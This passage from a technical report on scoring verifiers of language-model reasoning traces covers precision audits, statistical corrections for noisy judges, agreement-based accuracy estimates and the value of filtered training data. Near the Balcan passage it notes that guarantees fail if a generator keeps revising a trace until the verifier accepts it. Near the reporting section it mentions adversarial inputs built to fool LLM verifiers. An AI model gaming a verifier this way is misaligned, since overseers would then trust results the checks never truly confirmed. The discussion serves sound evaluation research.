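| LegalBench-SARA | 87.0% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 35.0% (g = 0.800) |

On ProofWriter, most accepted traces would be valid under any of these values. On BioASQ, precision is so close to base accuracy that almost any share of the accepted traces could be valid.

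Both assumptions can be tested with the iGSM results. Among valid traces, 99.5% had correct answers at 15 operations, 96.0% at 20, and 93.7% at 23. Most of the exceptions come from a gap in the checker, which confirms that a step uses the right quantities but not that it combines them correctly. In one problem, an enclosure holds two geckos with 6 bones each, seven crocodiles with none, and one lizard with 8, for a total of 20 bones. The checker passed a trace that multiplied the seven crocodiles by the lizard's 8 bones and the one lizard by the crocodiles' zero, giving 68, or 22 modulo 23. All 20 valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations have this fault, as do 124 of the 132 at 20.

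With a complete checker the first assumption would hold almost exactly in iGSM. In law or medicine it would fail more often if "valid" meant only that the steps follow, since a trace can reason perfectly from a misread statute. Wen and colleagues make a weaker assumption in their theory of reinforcement learning, that traces with correct reasoning are right more often than the rest. If α is the probability that a valid trace has the correct answer, the formula becomes

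v = (answer precision − g) / (α − g)

The simpler formula therefore underestimates the share of valid traces when α is below 1. Over all traces at 23 operations, it gives 38.5%, while the true share is 42.4%.

The second assumption is that a single g describes the invalid traces. The share of invalid traces with correct answers hardly changed with difficulty, staying at 32–34% between 20 and 23 operations. But g must be the share among *accepted* invalid traces, which depends on the verifier. If a developer keeps all 2,376 traces with correct answers at 23 operations and no others, answer precision is 100%, and the formula gives a validity precision of 100% for any g below 1. Only 68.4% of these traces are valid. Because the filter selects for correct answers, every accepted invalid trace has one, so the true g is 1 and the formula no longer works.

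A verifier without gold labels can have a similar effect if it solves the problem itself and accepts whatever matches its own answer. Having experts read a sample of accepted traces with correct answers is safer and avoids guessing g. If valid traces always have correct answers, validity precision equals answer precision multiplied by the share of that sample with valid reasoning. For example, if answer precision is 94.1% and the experts find invalid reasoning in one tenth of the sample, validity precision is 84.7%.

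### Scoring a reasoning verifier by answers

The main reasons to score by answers are practical. Once a test set has gold labels, checking another thousand traces takes almost no extra work, and two research groups will usually get the same result. Judging steps is slow, and experts can disagree about whether a missing justification is an error. Answers are also a reasonable substitute for judging steps when g is low or when the problems resemble the generator's training data, as the iGSM results at 15 operations suggest.

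The argument against scoring a verifier by final answers is that it lowers the score of a verifier that correctly rejects invalid reasoning. At 23 operations, the iGSM checker accepts 1,735 traces, of which 1,626 have correct answers. Scored by answers, its precision is 93.7% and its recall is 68.4%. Recall is low because the checker rejects 750 traces with correct answers, all of which broke its rules. A verifier that ignored the reasoning and solved each problem itself could score higher on both measures, even though it would accept traces that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning, such as the one about canned peas.

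Scores based on final answers are most misleading when researchers use them to compare different kinds of verifiers. A logic-based verifier may appear worse than a strong model judge because it rejects correct answers reached by invalid reasoning, or because it cannot translate valid arguments into formal logic. Recall falls in both cases, and researchers can tell which is happening only by reading the rejected traces.

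Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define success without using answers. A verifier is correct on a trace if it accepts every step of a faultless trace, or accepts each step up to the first faulty one and rejects that. To choose a verifier from a finite set of H candidates, one of which is perfect, they show that

(1 / ε) × (ln H + ln (1 / δ))

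labeled traces are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates and 5% for both ε and δ, that is about 340 traces. The number is encouraging, but real candidates may all be imperfect, and someone has to mark the first faulty step in each trace. The guarantee also covers only traces like those in the sample. As Balcan and colleagues point out, it fails if a generator keeps revising a trace until the verifier accepts it.

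Researchers can separately test whether imitating traces that reach correct answers through invalid reasoning makes a student model worse, by training it on traces with known faults.

### Selecting for checkability

A verifier also selects for traces it can check, whether or not the developer wants this. If a developer gave VeriCoT equal numbers of traces on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law, and its published pass rates held, puzzles would make up 53% of the accepted traces and tax law only 18%.

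Length has a similar effect. If a verifier has a 95% chance of translating each step, independently of the others, it would fully translate 77% of five-step traces but only 36% of twenty-step traces. A trace that spells out every inference gives the verifier more chances to fail than one that skips to the result, even if the longer trace is easier to follow.

Strict verification also affects which wording survives filtering. Formal logic deals with statements that are true or false, but reasoning traces also contain plans, doubts and changes of direction, such as "Let me try a smaller case first", that are neither. The LeanSide reviewers found that vague or trivial steps and those that made no definite claim were a common source of unfaithful translations, because the system turned them into stronger claims than the student had intended. A strict verifier would either reject such steps or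 check something the author did not mean.

Some pipelines rewrite the reasoning to match the output of formal checks. Cao and colleagues started with traces that had correct answers, split them into steps, and had a language model write a formal check for each step and predict the check's output. If the actual output differed only slightly from the prediction, the model rewrote the step to match the actual output. If the difference was larger, they discarded the check. The resulting reasoning agrees closely with its formal checks, but some of it differs from what the generator wrote.

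Students learn these stylistic features. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, even those the question didn't need. At 15 operations, 40% of that model's own traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. A student trained on logic-checked traces would probably also learn to write short, definite statements, and a reader could mistake that style for more careful reasoning.

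Developers can look for this effect without gold labels by comparing the accepted traces with the full pool for subject, length and the frequency of words such as "might" and "probably". They can also record "could not check" separately from "found an error", as CausalOPD does. Its main training method excludes traces with an unresolved step before the first error, while a separately tested version passes them to the teacher model for a second opinion. The second version keeps more of the hard-to-check reasoning, but what it keeps depends on a language model's judgment instead of an explicit rule.

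## Estimating precision with few or no gold labels

The precision figures in the earlier sections came from test sets with gold labels. A developer who filters 100,000 legal or medical traces has no answer key and may know only how many traces the verifier accepted. Experts can usually work out a few hundred answers, which is enough for a useful estimate of precision if the developer picks the right traces. Other methods need almost no labels because they use how often several verifiers agree, but they assume that the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated, which is often false.

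### What the pass rate leaves open

Feng and colleagues report a pass rate of 25.3% and a base accuracy of 81.4% for VeriCoT on BioASQ. These two numbers alone barely constrain precision. Wrong answers make up 18.6% of the traces. If VeriCoT accepted all of them, correct traces would make up only the remaining 6.7 points of the pass rate, and precision would be 6.7 / 25.3, or 26%. If it accepted none, precision would be 100%.

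In general, the lowest possible precision is

(pass rate + base accuracy − 1) / pass rate

or zero if that is negative. The highest is 100%, unless the verifier accepts more traces than there are correct ones. On the tax law questions, where VeriCoT accepted 15.2% of the traces and 20% of all answers were wrong, precision could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

If a developer can reasonably assume that the verifier does no worse than random choice, the lower limit on its precision on BioASQ rises to the base accuracy, 81.4%. But the range still includes both a verifier that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and one that never accepts a wrong answer. Estimating the base accuracy also requires labels.

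### Auditing a random sample

The most reliable approach is to have experts label a random sample of the accepted traces. If they find x correct answers among n traces, the estimate of precision is x / n. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval around it. With s for the share x / n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook interval, s ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n), works badly when precision is high because it can extend past 100% and has zero width if the auditors find no errors. The next table shows Wilson intervals for audits in which the auditors find 90% of the traces correct.

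| Accepted traces labeled | Correct | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% |
| 400 | 360 | 87–93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the size of the pool, so 200 labels give about as precise an estimate for a million accepted traces as for ten thousand. Halving the width takes about four times as many labels.

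If the auditors find no errors in n traces, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3 / n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate e, which gives roughly 3 / n when n is large. A sample of 100 traces with no errors therefore supports a precision of at least 97%, and a sample of 300 supports at least 99%. Claiming 99.9% requires about 3,000 labels with no errors.

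The same procedure estimates validity precision if the experts judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Either estimate applies only to this verifier, generator and set of problems, because error rates shift when the generator changes.

### Why recall needs rejected traces

An audit of accepted traces cannot measure recall because it leaves out the correct traces that the verifier rejected. Suppose the generator from the 1,000-trace example produces 100,000 traces and the verifier accepts 40,000, of which 36,000 are correct. The 60,000 rejected traces could contain between 0 and 60,000 correct answers, so recall could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%.

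Suppose the experts label 200 accepted traces and find 180 correct, then label 200 rejected traces and find 113 correct. Scaling each result to the size of its group gives 36,000 correct accepted traces and 33,900 correct rejected ones, so recall is about 51.5% and base accuracy about 70%. Combining the samples without scaling would give a recall of 180 / 293, or 61%, which is too high because rejected traces make up 60% of the pool but only half of the sample.

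*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a similar warning about an audit of its model judges. The researchers sampled 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's scores so that borderline cases would be well represented. They note that the resulting agreement rates describe this sample and not the judge's ordinary output. They also removed the model names and the judge's verdicts from the experts' sheets. Mixing accepted and rejected traces makes this kind of blinding possible, since an auditor who sees only accepted traces already knows the verifier's decision.

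The second sample also shows whether the verifier distinguishes correct traces from incorrect ones. With 200 labels in each group, a gap between 90% and 57% is easy to detect. A gap as small as VeriCoT's on BioASQ, about 84% against 80%, would take around 1,500 labels in each group to detect four times out of five.

### Several traces per problem

The intervals above assume that labeled traces are independent, but traces on the same problem are correlated, so the earlier correction for clustered samples applies. Suppose auditors label all eight traces on each of 100 problems. If the correlation within a problem is 0.53, the correction divides the sample size by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.71, so the 800 traces carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. If 90% are correct, the 95% interval is 85–94%, compared with 88–92% for 800 independent traces.

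The correlation comes from Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (GRPO is the reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at one problem). Xin collected 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored them with rule-based checkers, and measured how strongly the checkers' errors clustered within groups. The estimate was 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560). Clustering was strong for answers with square roots (0.69) and for intervals and tuples (0.66), but close to zero for answers with units. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.657.

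Shared difficulty may explain part of this clustering, but the cause does not affect the width of an audit's interval, since eight similar traces provide repetitive evidence either way. Xin's correlation may not carry over to a precision audit, because Xin measured errors in matching answers to a key, while the audit depends on how strongly correct answers cluster among accepted traces. A developer can estimate this clustering among accepted traces from the audit, but needs many problems. In one of Xin's categories, the correlation went from 0 with 29 groups to 0.66 with 243.

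Labeling one accepted trace per problem avoids this difficulty and is usually cheaper. The plain average of the results then estimates precision per problem. To estimate precision per trace, the developer weights each result by the number of accepted traces on that problem.

### Choosing which traces to label

Many verifiers produce a score as well as a verdict, and the score can make an audit more efficient. Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 accepted traces have high scores, and 96% of them are correct, while the other 10,000 have low scores, and 72% of them are correct. In stratified sampling, the auditors sample each group separately, and the developer weights each group's result by its share of the accepted traces: 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 72% = 90%.

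With 200 labels, a simple random sample would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Labeling 150 high-scoring traces and 50 low-scoring ones, in proportion to the groups' sizes, reduces it to 2.0. The best split, about 113 and 87, reduces it to 1.8 by labeling more of the low-scoring traces, whose correctness varies more. But the best split depends on each group's accuracy, which the developer does not know beforehand, and a bad guess can make the estimate worse than a proportional split would.

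Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems, all with complete human labels. They hid the labels, revealed only those that a procedure selected, and compared its estimate with the true average. After they divided the items into ten groups by score, the best fixed statistical correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Using a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest helped for 17 of the 19 systems, but the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional sample from each score group and a weighted average.

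### When the auditors make mistakes

Experts also make mistakes. In *VerifyBench*, Li and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92 between annotators who had reference answers. Auditors who must work out the answers themselves will presumably agree less.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing, corrects for known error rates. Let q₁ be the share of correct traces that auditors mark correct and q₀ the share of wrong traces that they mark wrong. Then

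precision = (share marked correct + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose auditors recognize 95% of correct traces and 80% of wrong ones, and mark 87.5% of the verifier's accepted traces as correct. The corrected precision is (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 90%. The uncorrected 87.5% is too low because the auditors wrongly fail more correct traces than they pass wrong ones. With the same error rates, the uncorrected figure would be too high if the true precision were below 80%.

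The error rates have to come from a calibration set of traces with trusted labels. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive an interval for the true accuracy that includes the uncertainty from this set. They simulated a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 answers to judge and 200 for calibration. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

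The formula divides by Youden's J for the auditors, so a small J magnifies errors. With a J of 0.75, a one-point error in the share marked correct becomes an error of 1.3 points in precision. With a J of 0.2, it becomes five points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore recommends checking J before trusting any corrected figure.

Fiedler also shows that a calibration set made for one model may not suit another. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers written by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those written by Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's calibration for both in that subject could rank the less accurate model first with high confidence.

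A precision audit has a related weakness, because the wrong traces in it have already passed the verifier and may be unusually hard for auditors to catch as well. If the auditors above caught only half of these traces instead of 80%, they would mark 90.5% of the accepted traces correct, and the formula would give a precision of 94% when the true value was 90%. The calibration set should therefore consist of accepted traces, not a mix of all the generator's output.

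The same formula can estimate precision on a new pool without labels if the verifier's error rates are known from an earlier pool. The example verifier has a recall of 51.4% and a false accept rate of 13.3%. If it accepts 30% of a new pool, base accuracy is (0.30 − 0.133) / 0.381, or about 44%, and by Bayes' rule precision is 75%. This works only if both error rates carry over to the new pool, and there are reasons to doubt that they do, as discussed in earlier sections. The verifier also needs a large J. With a J of 5 points, as VeriCoT had on BioASQ, a one-point change in the pass rate would move the estimated base accuracy by 20 points.

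### Stretching expert labels with a model judge

A developer can also have a language model judge all the accepted traces and use the expert labels to measure the judge's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. The judge has to add information beyond the verifier's verdict, which is the same for all accepted traces.

Suppose the judge approves 93% of the 40,000 accepted traces. Experts label a random sample of 200 and find 180 correct (90%), while the judge approves 188 of the same 200 (94%). The judge's approval rate is 4 points too high on the labeled traces, so subtracting 4 points from 93% gives an estimated precision of 89% for the whole set.

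The gain depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If the judge passed ten incorrect traces and failed two correct ones out of the 200, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the expert labels alone. Reaching 1.7 points without the judge would take about 300 expert labels. But if the judge disagreed with the experts on 12% of the traces, PPI would be less accurate than the expert labels alone, so even a fairly good judge can make too many mistakes to help when 90% of traces are correct.

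A later version, PPI++, handles this by giving the judge a weight:

precision = experts' share + weight × (judge's share overall − judge's share on labeled traces)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The developer chooses the weight that minimizes the variance. In this example, that weight is about 0.8, which gives an estimate of 89.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the calibration set is a random part of the pool. An audit can meet that condition by sampling its calibration set at random from the pool, so PPI++ is usually the better choice for audits. Rogan–Gladen is better when the calibration set comes from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that if the share of correct answers differs between the calibration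 set and the pool, but the judge's error rates are the same in both, Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased while PPI becomes biased.

Researchers are extending these methods to other uses of model judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies PPI to ranking models when earlier human votes determine which pair people compare next. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They use the few human labels to rule out implausible error rates, which introduces a little bias but makes the estimate less variable. A version that does this separately for different levels of judge confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% relative to the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

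Using a judge does not always reduce the number of gold labels needed. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers. For all seven, using the human labels directly would have given a lower-variance estimate than using them to correct the judge with Rogan–Gladen. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance.

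### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several verifiers check the same traces, their pattern of agreement gives some information about their accuracy. When the verifiers' mistakes are independent, accurate verifiers agree more often than inaccurate ones because they tend to reach the correct verdict.

The simplest case has three verifiers and a pool in which half the answers are correct. Each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent of the others'. Define the agreement between two verifiers as the share of traces on which their verdicts match minus the share on which they differ. If A and B match on 74% of the traces and differ on 26%, their agreement is 0.48. Under these assumptions,

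agreement of A and B = (2 × accuracy of A − 1) × (2 × accuracy of B − 1)

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknown accuracies, and the solution for A is

2 × accuracy of A − 1 = √(AB × AC / BC)

where AB is the agreement of A and B, and so on. Suppose the agreements are 0.48 for A and B, 0.40 for A and C, and 0.30 for B and C. For A, the square root of 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 75% for C. In a balanced pool like this one, those are also their precisions.

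This estimate requires no gold labels, but the developer has to assume that the three verifiers do better than chance. If all three were wrong as often as they are now right, they would agree with each other just as often.

Real verifiers usually have different error rates on correct and wrong answers, and base accuracy is rarely 50%. With three verifiers, there are then seven unknowns: three recalls, three false accept rates and the base accuracy. The verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of those combinations must add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the unknowns, but it leaves no data to test whether the verifiers' mistakes are independent. A fourth verifier would provide some data for that test.

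The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979 for human raters, finds such a solution iteratively. It starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if those labels were correct. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters that seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

The Hui–Walter method, from medical testing, needs only two verifiers but requires two pools with different base accuracies. Each pool supplies three independent numbers, and the six together determine each verifier's recall and false accept rate and each pool's base accuracy. The method assumes that each verifier has the same error rates in both pools. Using easy problems as one pool and hard problems as the other violates this assumption, because verifiers reject far more correct answers on hard problems.

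### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called Weaver, which combines up to 33 language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score responses) to choose the best of many responses to a question. Weaver turns every score into an accept-or-reject vote and discards verifiers that seem too unreliable. For each pair of remaining verifiers, it counts how often both accept, both reject, or they disagree. It then estimates each verifier's recall and false accept rate by moment matching, which searches for the values that best reproduce those counts and each verifier's pass rate.

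The covariance between two verifiers' verdicts shows why this can work. If their mistakes are independent, it equals

base accuracy × (1 − base accuracy) × J of the first × J of the second

Once base accuracy is known, the counts therefore determine each verifier's J, and the verifier's pass rate then gives its recall and precision. Weaver estimates base accuracy from a labeled set of about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten. Another variant fits separate estimates for easy and hard questions, but it needs more labels because it sorts questions by their ratio of correct to incorrect responses.

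Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 responses to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver selected a correct response 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for choosing the most common answer and 68.4% for taking the first response. Even a perfect selector would have reached only 91.9%, because some questions had no correct response among the 100.

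Those results are good evidence that the estimated weights help to rank responses, but weaker evidence that the method can estimate precision. When Weaver compares responses to the same question, an error that raises all their scores equally doesn't change their ranking, but it can make a precision estimate wrong. A precision estimate also depends directly on base accuracy, and an estimate of base accuracy from ten questions could easily be off by ten points or more.

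### Mistakes that verifiers share

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so they overestimate precision when verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose three verifiers each judge 80% of a balanced pool of 1,000 traces correctly, with the same accuracy on correct and wrong answers. All three are wrong on the same 100 traces. On the other 900, each is right 800 times and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them then match on about 822 traces, an agreement of 0.644, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%. Three copies of one verifier would agree on every trace, so the formula would give an accuracy of 100%.

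Problem difficulty has the same effect even when no verifier repeats another's mistake on a particular trace. The verifier in the earlier example with easy and hard problems had a precision of 86% without detecting any errors. If three such verifiers decide independently within each level of difficulty, and the calculation uses the correct base accuracy of 65%, the estimated precision is 99%. The estimate is too high because the verifiers agree by responding to difficulty, and the method treats their agreement as evidence that they can recognize correct answers.

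*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of model judges are correlated. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, classified the relationship between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. The gold label for each pair was the majority of 100 existing human answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With the same correction as for clustered traces, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

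All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, which would be expected to happen less than once if they were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, and the two with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. On this dataset, Dawid–Skene (70.7%) did slightly worse than a simple majority vote (72.0%).

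Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so the majority answer is not always the only reasonable one. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the figure was 1.99 votes. Kohli did not test how well judges check long reasoning traces, and newer models may behave differently.

A developer can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by combining verifiers that work differently, such as a logic solver, a program that recomputes the arithmetic, and a model that solves the problem without seeing the trace. The developer still needs a few hundred expert labels to find out whether the verifiers' mistakes are independent, and those labels could estimate precision directly. Agreement is therefore most useful for choosing which traces to label. Traces on which verifiers disagree are good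 candidates for extra checking, but the audit also needs to include some unanimous ones, because they contain the mistakes that all the verifiers share.

### What to report with a precision figure

A precision figure needs the number of labeled traces behind it and an interval. If several traces came from the same problem, the number of problems matters too, along with whether the average counts traces or problems. Readers also need the pass rate and base accuracy to tell how much the verifier contributed, and a labeled sample of rejected traces if the developer makes any claim about recall. For the audit in this section, a report could read:

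> The verifier accepted 40% of 100,000 traces. Of 200 accepted traces drawn at random, 180 had correct answers (90%, 95% interval 85–93%). Of 200 rejected traces drawn at random, 113 had correct answers (57%, interval 50–63%). Estimated base accuracy is 70% and estimated recall is 51%.

The report should name the generator and the problem set, and say who labeled the traces, how often the labelers agreed, and whether they saw the verifier's verdict. If a model judge or a statistical correction contributed to the estimate, the report should also give its error rates and say where the calibration set came from. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the verifier's version and settings, the share of traces it could process, and how often it returned no usable verdict. For verifiers that are language models, they also ask for tests with inputs designed to fool them, because a random audit may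 not include any such inputs.

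## How strict to be: purity against quantity

In the 1,000-trace example, which verifier selects better training data depends on whether the developer is limited by training capacity or by the supply of traces. The example verifier accepts 360 correct traces and 40 wrong ones, while the looser one accepts 640 and 160. If the developer can train on only 400 traces but can easily generate more, the verifier with higher precision is better, because each trace it accepts is more likely to be correct. If the developer has only these 1,000 traces, perhaps because they cover every available tax case, every rejection makes the training set smaller, and the looser verifier's 280 extra correct traces may be worth its 120 extra wrong ones.

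### What a wrong example costs

For a simple case, learning theory quantifies how the harm from wrong examples compares with the harm from having fewer examples. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents a result that Angluin and Laird published in 1988. A learner is given a finite list of rules for sorting inputs into two classes, and the list includes the true rule. A random process flips each training label with the same probability e, which is below one half and does not depend on the input. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

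A rule that is wrong on a share R of inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

e + R × (1 − 2e)

The true rule still disagrees least, so noise doesn't change the ranking. But it shrinks the gaps between rules by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with one over its square. So n noisy examples are worth roughly

n × (1 − 2e)²

clean ones. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses a different bound on the number of examples, with the same factor for noise.

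If e is the share of wrong traces in a training set, 1 − 2e equals 2 × precision − 1. Squaring this gives the size of the equivalent clean set as a fraction of the original. The fraction is 64% for a set that is 90% correct, 16% for one that is 70% correct, and zero for one that is 50% correct. The equivalent numbers of clean traces for the 1,000-trace example are as follows.

| | Example verifier | Looser verifier | Accept everything |
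|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Value of all accepted traces | 256 | 288 | 160 |
| Value of 400 accepted traces | 256 | 144 | 64 |

The example verifier is much better for filling 400 places, and the looser one is slightly better for a fixed pool.

Reasoning traces violate several of the formula's assumptions. Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the errors are spread across different wrong answers, which probably makes them less harmful than the formula implies. But a generator's mistakes are not random, and if it always misreads the same clause of a statute, more data will only repeat the misreading.

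Diochnos also covers the worst case, in which an adversary controls a randomly chosen share of the examples and can change both the input and the label. Once that share reaches ε / (1 + ε), no method can guarantee an error rate below ε. For a target of 5%, the limit is 4.8%. The adversary picks one rare input and sends it with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so no amount of data reveals the correct label. A generator that gets a rare type of question wrong half the time could have a similar effect, even if 95% of the training set is correct.

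### Filtering a fixed pool with VeriCoT

The next table shows the results of applying the same formula to the pass rates and precision that Feng, Weir and colleagues published for VeriCoT. A value of 1 is that of a pool of the original size with no wrong answers. The last two rows give the value of each place in the training set.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool, all traces | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
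| Fixed pool, accepted traces only | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Per place, random traces | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Per place, accepted traces | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

When the number of examples is fixed, filtering gives better results on all three test sets. When the pool is fixed, so filtering leaves fewer examples, it still helps on ProofWriter but loses more than two thirds of the value on BioASQ and more than three quarters on tax law.

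The BioASQ result holds at any precision. VeriCoT accepted 25.3% of the traces, so even if every one had been correct, their value would have been 0.253, below the 0.39 for the whole pool. In general, filtering cannot increase the value of a fixed pool under this formula if the pass rate is below (2 × base accuracy − 1)². A developer can check this before measuring precision.

The advantage per place on BioASQ could easily be chance, because precision there was barely above base accuracy. A developer would also need to generate about 39,500 traces to fill 10,000 places, compared with about 22,100 on ProofWriter.

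### Marginal precision

A developer who loosens a verifier needs to know the marginal precision, which is the share of correct answers among only the traces that the looser rule adds. Moving from the example verifier to the looser one adds 400 traces, of which 280 are correct, so marginal precision is 70%. Accepting everything adds another 200, of which only 60 are correct, so marginal precision falls to 30%. The full pool's overall precision of 70% doesn't show that most of those last 200 traces are incorrect.

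The noise formula gives a rule for when such a group is worth adding. If a set contains C correct and W wrong traces, its value is (C − W)² / (C + W). A small extra group raises this value if

marginal precision > 1/4 + (precision of the current set) / 2

The threshold is 70% for a set that is 90% correct, and 75% for one that is entirely correct. Adding somewhat worse traces can therefore improve a set even though its precision falls. A large group can be worth adding even if its precision is slightly below the threshold, because the threshold drops as the set's precision falls. It is therefore safest to compare the totals with and without the group.

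VeriCoT's self-reflection results are a real example. The model rewrote only the traces that had failed, so the increase in VCAR divided by the increase in pass rate gives the precision of the newly accepted traces. On ProofWriter that is 11.6 / 14.9, the 78% given earlier. The traces accepted at first were 94% correct, which makes the threshold 72%, so the new traces are worth adding. They raise the value of the accepted set from 0.35 to 0.39 and lower its precision from 94% to 90%. The model also changed the text of the traces, so this is not quite the same as loosening the rule. With only about 60 new traces, the 95% interval for marginal precision is roughly 65–86%, so the true figure could be below the threshold.

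Marginal precision is 84% on tax law (8.4 / 10.0) and 93% on BioASQ (7.5 / 8.1). When the feedback included the judge's assessment of the premises, the BioASQ figure was 83% (9.6 / 11.6). The two BioASQ figures are based on only 28 and 39 new traces, so the difference between them means little.

### The breakdown point

A set of traces can also be so bad that adding more of it never helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) calculated where this happens for a simple student, a linear classifier trained on filtered machine-written labels. In their model, inputs come from two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. A generator produces the labels, and a verifier independently keeps or rejects each example. They let the number of examples go to infinity.

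The outcome depends on whether the generator's error rate is above or below a breakdown point. In the notation used earlier, with p for base accuracy, r for recall and f for the false accept rate, the student succeeds if

1 − p < 1 / (1 + f / r)

Below the breakdown point, the student agrees with the best possible classifier on every input, but above that point it learns to give the opposite answer every time.

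The condition is a statement about precision. The right-hand side equals r / (r + f), so multiplying both sides by r + f gives (1 − p) × (r + f) < r. Subtracting (1 − p) × r from both sides leaves

(1 − p) × f < p × r

The left side is the share of the pool that is wrong and accepted, and the right side is the share that is correct and accepted. So the student succeeds exactly when answer precision is above one half. A verifier with VeriCoT's error rates on ProofWriter would meet this condition even if the generator were wrong 83% of the time.

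This result makes verification look easier than it is. With infinite data, a set that is 51% correct is as good as one that is 99% correct, because even a small majority of correct labels is eventually enough to settle every case. With finite data, the noise formula implies that it takes 2,500 examples at 51% precision to match one clean example. The theorem also assumes two classes, so each input has only one possible wrong label. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating machine-written data as noisy labels ignores how inputs and labels depend on each other in a real generator. In their own model, performance changes smoothly with the quality of the verifier rather than abruptly.

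### Experiments with imperfect selection

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested their theory in three settings. In simulations with finite data, a perfect verifier made machine-labeled data as good as clean data. With a weak verifier, the student did best at around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. The weak verifier's mistakes are probably biased in the same direction, so a student trained on more data reproduces them more faithfully. Random noise would average out and would not produce this pattern.

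The second experiment used a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which a program can compute exactly. The generator was trained on 200,000 examples, and 20.2% of its predictions were within 1% of the true values. The verifier kept all of these accurate predictions and a fixed share of the rest. Without verification, a student trained on 10 million predictions did worse than the generator, despite having 50 times as much data. With a perfect verifier, which kept only the accurate predictions, accuracy almost doubled.

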